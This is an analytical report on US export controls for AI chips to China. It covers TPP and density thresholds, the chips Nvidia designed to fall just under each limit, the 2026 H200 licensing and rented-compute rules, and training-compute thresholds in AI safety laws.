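- a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, adding up all the chip's connections in both directions except those to its working memory

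BIS presumed it would refuse most applications. It wanted to keep China's military from using advanced chips to plan operations, design weapons and run surveillance systems, and it was especially concerned about supercomputers. The chips in a supercomputer exchange data constantly, which probably explains the limit on links between chips.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Its TPP was 4,992, 4% over the limit, and its connections carried about 660 GB/s. Nvidia cut the NVLink speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, left the arithmetic throughput unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which had the same TPP and memory as the H100, but its connections carried about 530 GB/s instead of 1,030.

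Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could lower whichever figure mattered least to its customers. Slower links matter only when chips exchange a lot of data. A model that fitted on one H800 ran as fast as on an H100, and engineers could arrange larger jobs so that the chips communicated less. The Institute for Progress writes that H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before BIS blocked them, and that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the Nvidia chips used for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

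The 2022 definition was also ambiguous. BIS took the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation. Chips usually add the results of 8-bit multiplications to a 32-bit running total, so someone reading the rule literally could give a chip four times the intended score. Companies complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning, and BIS replaced the formula with TPP a year later.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

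By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside its first rule could train AI models almost as well as those inside it. It dropped the link speed from the licence test and adopted TPP and performance density. For data-centre chips going to China, the new rule created three outcomes:

| Outcome | Values |
|---|---|
| Licence required, refusal presumed | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
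| Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP from 1,600 to 4,800 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Neither | Anything lower |

BIS added density so that buyers couldn't get around the TPP limit with a larger number of small chips. Suppose a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,800 into four chips of 200 square millimetres. Each has a TPP of only 1,700, far below 4,800, but its density is still 8.5, so it needs a licence. The density threshold of 5.92 is about the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimetres, roughly the size of the H100's die.

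BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, including most gaming cards. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In most of those countries, BIS presumed approval for buyers without a Chinese parent company.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which used the H100's large die with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP was 2,368, which is 1.3% below the threshold of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, which is 9% below the threshold of 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notification. Nvidia prepared two smaller chips at the same time. By analysts' usual figures, the L20 has a density of about 3.1, just under 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under 1,600.

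| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,030 GB/s | 530 GB/s | 1,030 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |

When BIS limited the bandwidth of links between chips, Nvidia reduced that bandwidth. After BIS switched to limiting arithmetic throughput, Nvidia restored the link bandwidth, reduced the throughput and added memory, which neither rule had limited.

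### December 2024: memory sold on its own

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Chinese companies could design AI processors but relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule requires a licence for any HBM stack that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area.

According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* reports 1,200 GB/s for one of Micron's stacks. On a typical footprint of 110 to 120 square millimetres, that is about 10 GB/s per square millimetre, five times the limit. Ordinary computer memory is far below the limit. BIS limited density rather than bandwidth per stack because a chip maker could replace one fast stack with several small, slower ones at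 little extra cost.

The control covers only HBM sold separately. When HBM is packaged with a processor, BIS judges the finished chip by its TPP and density, and it considered those limits sufficient. The H20 was below them, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy 96 GB of HBM separately could still buy an H20 containing 96 GB.

A leak also weakened the control. According to the Institute for Progress, news of the plan got out nearly six months before the rule, and Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's supply of HBM.

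### April 2025: a licence for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or pass them on to one. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips also needed licences.

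The Institute for Progress had made the supercomputer argument shortly before. BIS already barred exports of chips for Chinese supercomputers above a set speed, and the institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach it. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. To comply, they would have had to spread the chips over roughly 500 separate sites.

BIS published no threshold. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) concludes that BIS probably acted through private letters to Nvidia and AMD, which take effect without a new regulation. The only available values are in the H20's data sheet, which lists 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and about 1,030 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. Other companies had no official text to check their chips against, and it's unclear what counts as matching a "combination". However, a letter takes effect quickly and gives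 designers no exact limit to design up to.

Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived, and that it then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. The White House wanted 15% of the revenue in return, but had not written the arrangement into a regulation by late August, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales* (Duffy, 2025) reports that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July.

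The easing changed little. By its November 2025 report, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library (2025). At about $12,000 each, the price implied by the earlier orders, that is some 4,000 chips. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying H20s.

### January 2026: limits on TPP and memory bandwidth

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS turned this into a rule on 15 January 2026. The Federal Register text keeps the licence requirement, but for exports to China and Macau, BIS no longer presumes refusal if a chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It reviews these applications case by case and can still refuse them.

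The applicant must also:

- report the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity in the package and peak power at maximum TPP, and explain any changes since launch
- show that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users
- keep exports within a volume limit tied to American sales
- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks
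- list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries, and make sure that nobody passes models trained on the chips to users BIS doesn't know about
- have a qualified American laboratory test every shipment

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, but most of Nvidia's chips are made abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains that a seller must first import the chips and pay a 25% tariff. The law firm suggests that the tariff may be a way for the government to collect its share of the revenue, since the law forbids charging fees for export licences. The policy also excludes Chinese companies' sites abroad. ByteDance could receive H200s in Beijing, but BIS would still presume denial for shipments to a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia.

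### Why the two values admit the H200 and the MI325X

BIS doesn't explain why it set the limits at 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB/s for memory bandwidth, but it names the H200 and the MI325X as chips that qualify. The simplest explanation is that it started from the H200 and raised both limits until AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X, also qualified. The MI325X is about 0.5% below the TPP limit and 8% below the memory bandwidth limit.

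| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No, above both limits |
| One-die B200 (hypothetical) | about 18,000 | about 4,000 GB/s | Within both limits |

Because the limits were raised for AMD, a chip could have 33% more TPP and 35% more memory bandwidth than the H200 and still fall below both. A designer could use five memory stacks as fast as Micron's, for a total of 6,000 GB/s, but six at full speed would exceed the bandwidth limit. BIS doesn't limit interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity or density, though it requires applicants to report the first two.

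The last row of the table shows the obvious next design, a B200 with one of its two large dies. It would have about half of each of the B200's figures and pass easily. Two other parts of the rule are obstacles to exporting it. In its summary, BIS restricts the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, although it doesn't repeat this in the regulatory text. The volume limit is more effective because it depends on American sales of the same product, so a chip that Nvidia made only for China, as it did the H20, would have an allowance of zero.

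### What the laboratory can confirm

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It has to confirm that TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. Applicants must also report peak power, but BIS doesn't include it in that list. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and the exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another approved laboratory.

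Capacity is easy to check, and a standard test can measure memory bandwidth closely. TPP is harder because it is a theoretical maximum. A real program always runs somewhat below the peak, so a chip that scores 19,000 in a test could have a true TPP of 20,000 or 22,000. The laboratory would do better to calculate the peak from the chip's parts. The H100, for example, has 528 Tensor Cores, each of which does 1,024 FP16 operations per tick of a clock that runs at 1.83 billion ticks a second:

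528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion FP16 operations per second

Multiplying the H100's peak 16-bit throughput, in trillions of operations per second, by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. A laboratory can count the working cores and measure the clock speed. For the MI325X, the clock measurement would need to be very accurate, because a clock 1% faster than AMD states would put the chip over the limit. The laboratory should also check whether a buyer could raise the clock speed or switch disabled units back on after delivery.

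BIS lets the laboratory pick a representative sample from each batch to test, and sets no sample size. Sampling works well if the whole batch is wrong, but poorly if someone has mixed in a few faster chips. If 1% of a batch were faster chips, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance.

### What happened to the licensed chips

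BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that the chips were delivered.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products, not just the H200. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS approved.

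China was the tighter constraint. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing two unnamed people, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The article also cites an earlier report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for running models and save the H200s for training. At the prices above, the Hong Kong stock would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. Nvidia must have sold most of those chips in other quarters, or not yet counted them as sold.

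Chinese companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had lost his job as chief executive the week before, and BIS had issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* adds that lawmakers from both parties had been pressing the company over China's access to its chips.

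Chips below the thresholds may now matter more than licensed ones. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, more than 14 times the licensed sales in the October quarter. If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, the 3 million cards would have as much peak throughput as about 900,000 H100s. The actual total may be much lower, but a limit on each chip does little to restrict how much computing power a buyer can collect.

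### The case for keeping China on American technology

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January rule by arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia had made the same argument for longer and in more detail. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions* reported that Kress called it an open question whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms, and argued that the restrictions had spurred China to innovate. NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings* quoted Huang as saying that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally".

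The best argument for this view is that Chinese researchers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Huang says about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and they write programs for the chips they can get. Their work on Nvidia's chips makes CUDA more useful to everyone else, whereas work on Huawei's chips helps Huawei improve CANN. The United States also keeps a large lead under this policy, because the H200 has about a ninth of Rubin's TPP.

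The H200 isn't far ahead of Chinese chips. Its TPP is about 25% higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and its memory bandwidth is 50% higher. A Chinese developer who can't buy an H200 therefore has a usable alternative, which supports Nvidia's argument that a ban sends customers to Huawei.

But Huawei can't make enough chips for its current customers. While that lasts, an H200 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would provide about 1.7 times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025.

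The dependence that Nvidia hoped for also needs Beijing's cooperation. After Washington allowed exports of the H20, Chinese officials told companies to avoid it. After Washington allowed the H200, Chinese officials held most of the chips at the border and steered companies towards domestic processors for running models. American restrictions are evidently not the only reason China is trying to replace American chips. Nvidia's argument holds up better for training, where Beijing let in a limited number of H200s and where Chinese chips are furthest behind.

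### The case for limiting memory and inference chips

The Institute for Progress and its allies in Congress think BIS has been limiting the wrong chip specification. When BIS wrote its first rules, most of the computing behind a leading AI model went into training it once. Developers now also run models to produce training data, teach them by trial and error, and let them reason at length before answering. This work depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

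In an April 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the previous administration had barred HBM as an essential component of inference chips but left the chips themselves unrestricted (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She and the institute also objected that Nvidia was using scarce factory capacity to make chips for China while American companies waited for theirs.

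The 1.3 million H20s on order show how much the choice of figure matters:

| Measure | 1.3 million H20s equal |
|---|---|
| TPP | about 194,000 H100s |
| Measured output when serving many users | about 430,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1.55 million H100s |

The middle row is a rough estimate based on the server measurements described earlier. It suggests that TPP understated the H20's value for running models by a factor of more than two. The same measurements weaken the institute's broader claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference.

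The capacity argument is sound for chips that Nvidia hasn't made yet. An H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has only about 15% of its TPP, so every H20 that Nvidia cancels could free capacity to make a much faster chip. But blocking sales of finished H20s frees no capacity, and Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows that it already had many H20s or had committed to buying the parts.

The institute proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that is already controlled, or it could add a memory bandwidth limit to those on TPP and density. BIS could write the HBM rule quickly because the definitions exist, but the rule would treat an H20 and an H200 alike and miss a card that uses ordinary graphics memory, however fast that memory became. A bandwidth limit would cover both kinds of memory, and BIS could adjust it as chips improve. Neither approach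 would cover a chip like Groq's, which keeps the model in SRAM on the processor.

BIS adopted the second idea, a limit on memory bandwidth, in January 2026 but used it to loosen the rules. Its limit of 6,500 GB/s is 63% above the bandwidth of the H20, so it allows chips that are better at running models than the H20, which the institute wanted to block. Blocking the H20 would require a limit below 4,000 GB/s. A limit of 3,000 GB/s would exclude the H20, H100, H800 and H200, but not the older A100 and A800, which have about 2,000 GB/s.

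Any limit also depends on enforcement. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If that's right, some of China's best training hardware exceeds the threshold.

### A checklist for drafting or judging a threshold

1. Name the work that the rule should make harder. Check the limit against a training run, a chatbot with one user and a service with thousands.
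2. Design the best chip that the wording allows. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds several limits, work out which figure is cheapest to cut.
3. List every chip within about 20% of each line, including competitors' products and half-size versions of newer chips.
4. Compare a million chips just below the line with the chips above it, in memory bandwidth as well as TPP.
5. Apply the rule to both parts and finished products. A buyer shouldn't be able to get a restricted part by buying an unrestricted chip that contains it.
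6. Find out what the buyer can get elsewhere, and in what quantity. One good domestic chip doesn't make a control pointless if its maker can produce only a few.
7. Define each figure so that two engineers would calculate the same value, and leave more room between the line and the nearest legal chip than the laboratory's margin of error.
8. Keep the time between the first public hint and the effective date short, because buyers will use it to stockpile.

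## Limiting total computing power and training runs

A per-chip limit does little to stop a buyer from collecting many chips that comply with it, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did when they ordered 3 million graphics cards. A company can also rent chips abroad that it can't legally import. Governments have therefore limited totals. Export rules limit the combined throughput of many chips, and AI safety laws use the number of operations in a training run.

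### How renting got around the chip limits

For years BIS treated renting out a computer as a service that its rules didn't cover. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power doesn't send its customer any hardware, software or technology.

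In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule didn't mention renting chips. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), demand for advanced chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers. Smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips that they could apparently use legally abroad.

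Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for chips sent to Chinese companies' own sites outside China. The announcement didn't settle whether a Chinese company could rent chips from someone else.

### The supercomputer definition

The oldest of these limits applies to a single machine. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) and has a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. A supplier needs a licence for chips it knows will go into such a machine in China, even if each chip is below the limits for individual chips.

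The number of H100s that make a supercomputer depends on which rate one counts:

| H100 rate | Trillions/s per chip | Limit | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 | 100 petaflops | about 1,490 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 200 petaflops | about 2,990 |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 494.5 | 200 petaflops | about 400 |

TF32 is only about as precise as FP16, so an exporter could argue that it isn't true 32-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress must have counted TF32 operations when it calculated that 2,700 H20s would make a supercomputer, because an H20 does 74 trillion of them per second and only 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores.

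The volume in the definition is large enough for 400 racks of the size in BIS's example, which take up 104 cubic feet each. With four eight-chip servers in each rack, they would hold 12,800 H100s. An operator could escape the definition by spreading chips across enough buildings and linking them with fibre. The slower links would have severely slowed a scientific supercomputer, but much AI work tolerates them. The 64-bit limit is also becoming less relevant, since Nvidia's recent chips have less 64-bit throughput than the H100 and far more of the low-precision throughput that AI uses.

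### The quantity limits of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, so the government could influence where companies trained those models by controlling where they built the clusters.

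Small buyers were one exception. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed a buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 1,700 H100s

BIS designed this limit to be hard to get around by splitting orders. It applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company and counted shipments from all sellers together. The buyer had to certify that it was under the limit and tell BIS when it reached it. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo couldn't use the exception. But the limit reset every January, so a buyer could have bought about 5,100 H100s in three years.

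Larger limits would have applied to countries and cloud companies. Most countries outside a group of close allies would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. A specially authorised company from an allied country could have placed no more than 25% of its AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, outside the allied group.

Exporters never had to comply with these limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The limits stayed in the published regulations until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and the copy on CustomsMobile still included the 25% cap that August. Older guides may still give the figure of 26.9 million TPP, which no longer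 applies.

### A share of American shipments

The January 2026 rule on sales to China limits quantity as well as individual chips. The aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there (Federal Register, 2026). Both totals start when the product first went on sale in the United States. The rule's introduction describes the limit as a share of units, which is equivalent if every unit has the same TPP.

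Suppose Nvidia has delivered 2 million H200s to American customers. It could send up to 1 million to China, with a combined TPP of 15.8 billion. If AMD has delivered 200,000 MI325Xs, it has a separate allowance of 100,000.

This limit keeps China's supply of a product below America's, but it doesn't set a fixed total. The allowance grows with American sales and stops growing when American customers move to newer chips. The limit also doesn't count the other chips each country has. American buyers have been adding Blackwell chips that Nvidia can't sell to China, so China's share of new computing power could be far below 50% even if Nvidia used its whole allowance.

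### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

A BIS rule aimed at rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The countries are Macau and the 22 in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries.

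National Law Review converts the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Only the computing power that the listed companies can use counts towards the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s has 158 million TPP, but it stays under the limit if it rents no more than 757 of them to Chinese companies.

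It is less clear whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in its summary and "an entity" in its background section, and law firms' descriptions vary in the same way. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each have 1.6 million TPP individually and 15.8 million together. The safer approach for an operator is to count all the customers' TPP together.

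According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), aggregate TPP covers the advanced chips and equipment that BIS already controls. Graphics cards outside those controls don't count toward the total, however many a Chinese company rents.

BIS now also reads its October 2023 rule as covering some rentals. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier needs a licence under that rule if a company from a listed country uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to sites that the 12 million limit would miss:

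| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | Yes, 15.8 million | No |
| 600 H100s | 400 | No, 6.3 million | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s | 300 | No, 4.7 million | No |

BIS says the 2023 rule has always had this meaning and that companies that have violated it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals significant but contestable.

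The new limit still applies after delivery. If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to listed companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

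Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media companies, doesn't need a licence if the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A chip's TPP is the same for either use, so applying this exception requires knowing what the customer runs.

The rule does not limit rentals inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new limit, but renting them in Frankfurt would trigger it.

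### What 12 million TPP can train

An analyst can estimate a training run's size from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

For 758 H100s running for 90 days at their FP16 peak, with 35% utilisation:

758 × 7,776,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

There is a shortcut that doesn't require choosing a chip. Dividing the limit by the bit length gives the peak rate in trillions of operations per second. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion FLOP/s. The answer depends heavily on the number format:

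| Format | Peak rate at 12 million TPP (FLOP/s) | 90 days at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, Tensor Cores | 3.75 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| FP16 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| FP8 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| FP4 | 3 × 10^18 | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

A customer who learns to train in shorter formats can train a larger model under the same limit. The shortcut doesn't work for chips whose TPP differs between formats. About 86 Rubin GPUs reach 12 million TPP, but in FP16 they would perform only 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than half as much as the H100s.

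Utilisation affects the total about as much as number format does. Over Epoch AI's utilisation range of 20% to 70%, the FP16 total runs from 1.2 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

These runs are large but well below the biggest ones. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company renting 757 H100s could match that in about five months. The limit doesn't restrict how long a customer uses the chips, so a customer just below it could train for a year and reach about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in FP16.

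### Training-compute thresholds in law

Safety laws use the number of operations in a training run, wherever the chips are. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the hardware formula above as one way to estimate whether a model has passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers can instead estimate the number from the model's design, at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text for a typical language model. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and expects an estimate before the main training run starts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will do so.

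A developer using 4,000 H100s for 100 days could do 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the chips' FP16 peak. At 35% utilisation the total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, while at 20% it is 0.7 × 10^25. The total passes the threshold at about 29% utilisation, so an outsider who knows only the number of chips and days can't tell whether the model exceeds it.

An official can check one method against the other. If the developer says that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the second method gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would mean the chips achieved only 18% of their peak. The official could reasonably ask whether failures, slow communication or unreported training explain the gap.

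The peak rate in the formula has to match the number format used in the training run. If an official assumes FP16 when the developer used FP8, the estimate will be half the actual total, assuming the same utilization.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Also depends on | H100s to reach it in 90 days (FP16, 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate smaller models | about 3,700 |
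| California's frontier AI law | more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | about 37,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | about 37,000 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill) | more than 10^26 operations | None | about 37,000 |

The EU counts computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The revenue test keeps a small company that raises enough money for one large run from facing the same duties as Google. California and New York differ more in what they require than in whom they cover. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually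 gives them 15 days.

No federal training-compute threshold is in force. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Senate bill in the table, which would require developers that train systems with more than 10^26 operations to let the Department of Energy evaluate them. By December 2026 members of Congress had also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. Developers would therefore probably still have to calculate whether they had passed the states' thresholds.

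### How officials could check

The November rule relies mainly on customer records. A chip supplier must be able to show BIS how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Rental contracts and bills can show how many chips a customer had and for how long, two of the four numbers in the hardware formula.

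These records are weakest when a customer works for someone else. Holland & Knight explains that the limit can apply when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre operator in Japan may know that it rents 2,000 H100s to a Singaporean start-up but not who paid the start-up to train a model.

Officials would also have to decide which sites to count together. BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. An operator with three sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies has 14.2 million TPP if the sites are linked and 4.7 million at each if they aren't. Officials could tell which is true from network diagrams and job-scheduling logs. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power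 that serves listed customers from the rest.

Power use is a poor test at this scale. The IT power of 758 H100s is about 1.1 MW, and 334 Blackwell GPUs need only about 0.7 MW. In May 2025, BIS guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 MW, enough for about 6,900 H100s, or nine times the new limit. In a large data centre with many customers, a building-wide meter can't show which customer used the electricity. Malaysia's planned disclosures would have the same problem, although they could help inspectors find missing chips.

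Tamper-proof counters of each chip's operations could measure training compute directly, without the need to guess utilisation. Nvidia's management software already reports how busy each GPU is, but the operator controls that software and could alter the records. Even a tamper-proof counter wouldn't show who the customer is or whether the operations trained a model or ran one.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model in its memory, and the developer would give inspectors a history of the training run that matched the records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If 758 of an operator's 50,000 chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The proposal needs secure hardware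 and access to the chips, so it would suit a treaty between governments better than a rule that BIS could enforce now.

### Splitting a job between providers

The largest gap in the November rule is that it counts TPP by data centre rather than by buyer, as the abandoned Diffusion Rule did. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each provider would supply 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit, but the company would have 111 million.

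Training one model across all ten would be slow over ordinary internet connections, and BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites. Generating synthetic data and running a finished model for the public are easier to split because they need almost no communication between sites. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, where many copies of a model attempt problems separately. BIS could close the gap by requiring providers to report their large customers from listed countries and adding up the reports. It would then learn about many more legal rentals than it does under the current rule.

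### Development that relies on inference

Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it reasons at length before answering. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computation their users can afford.

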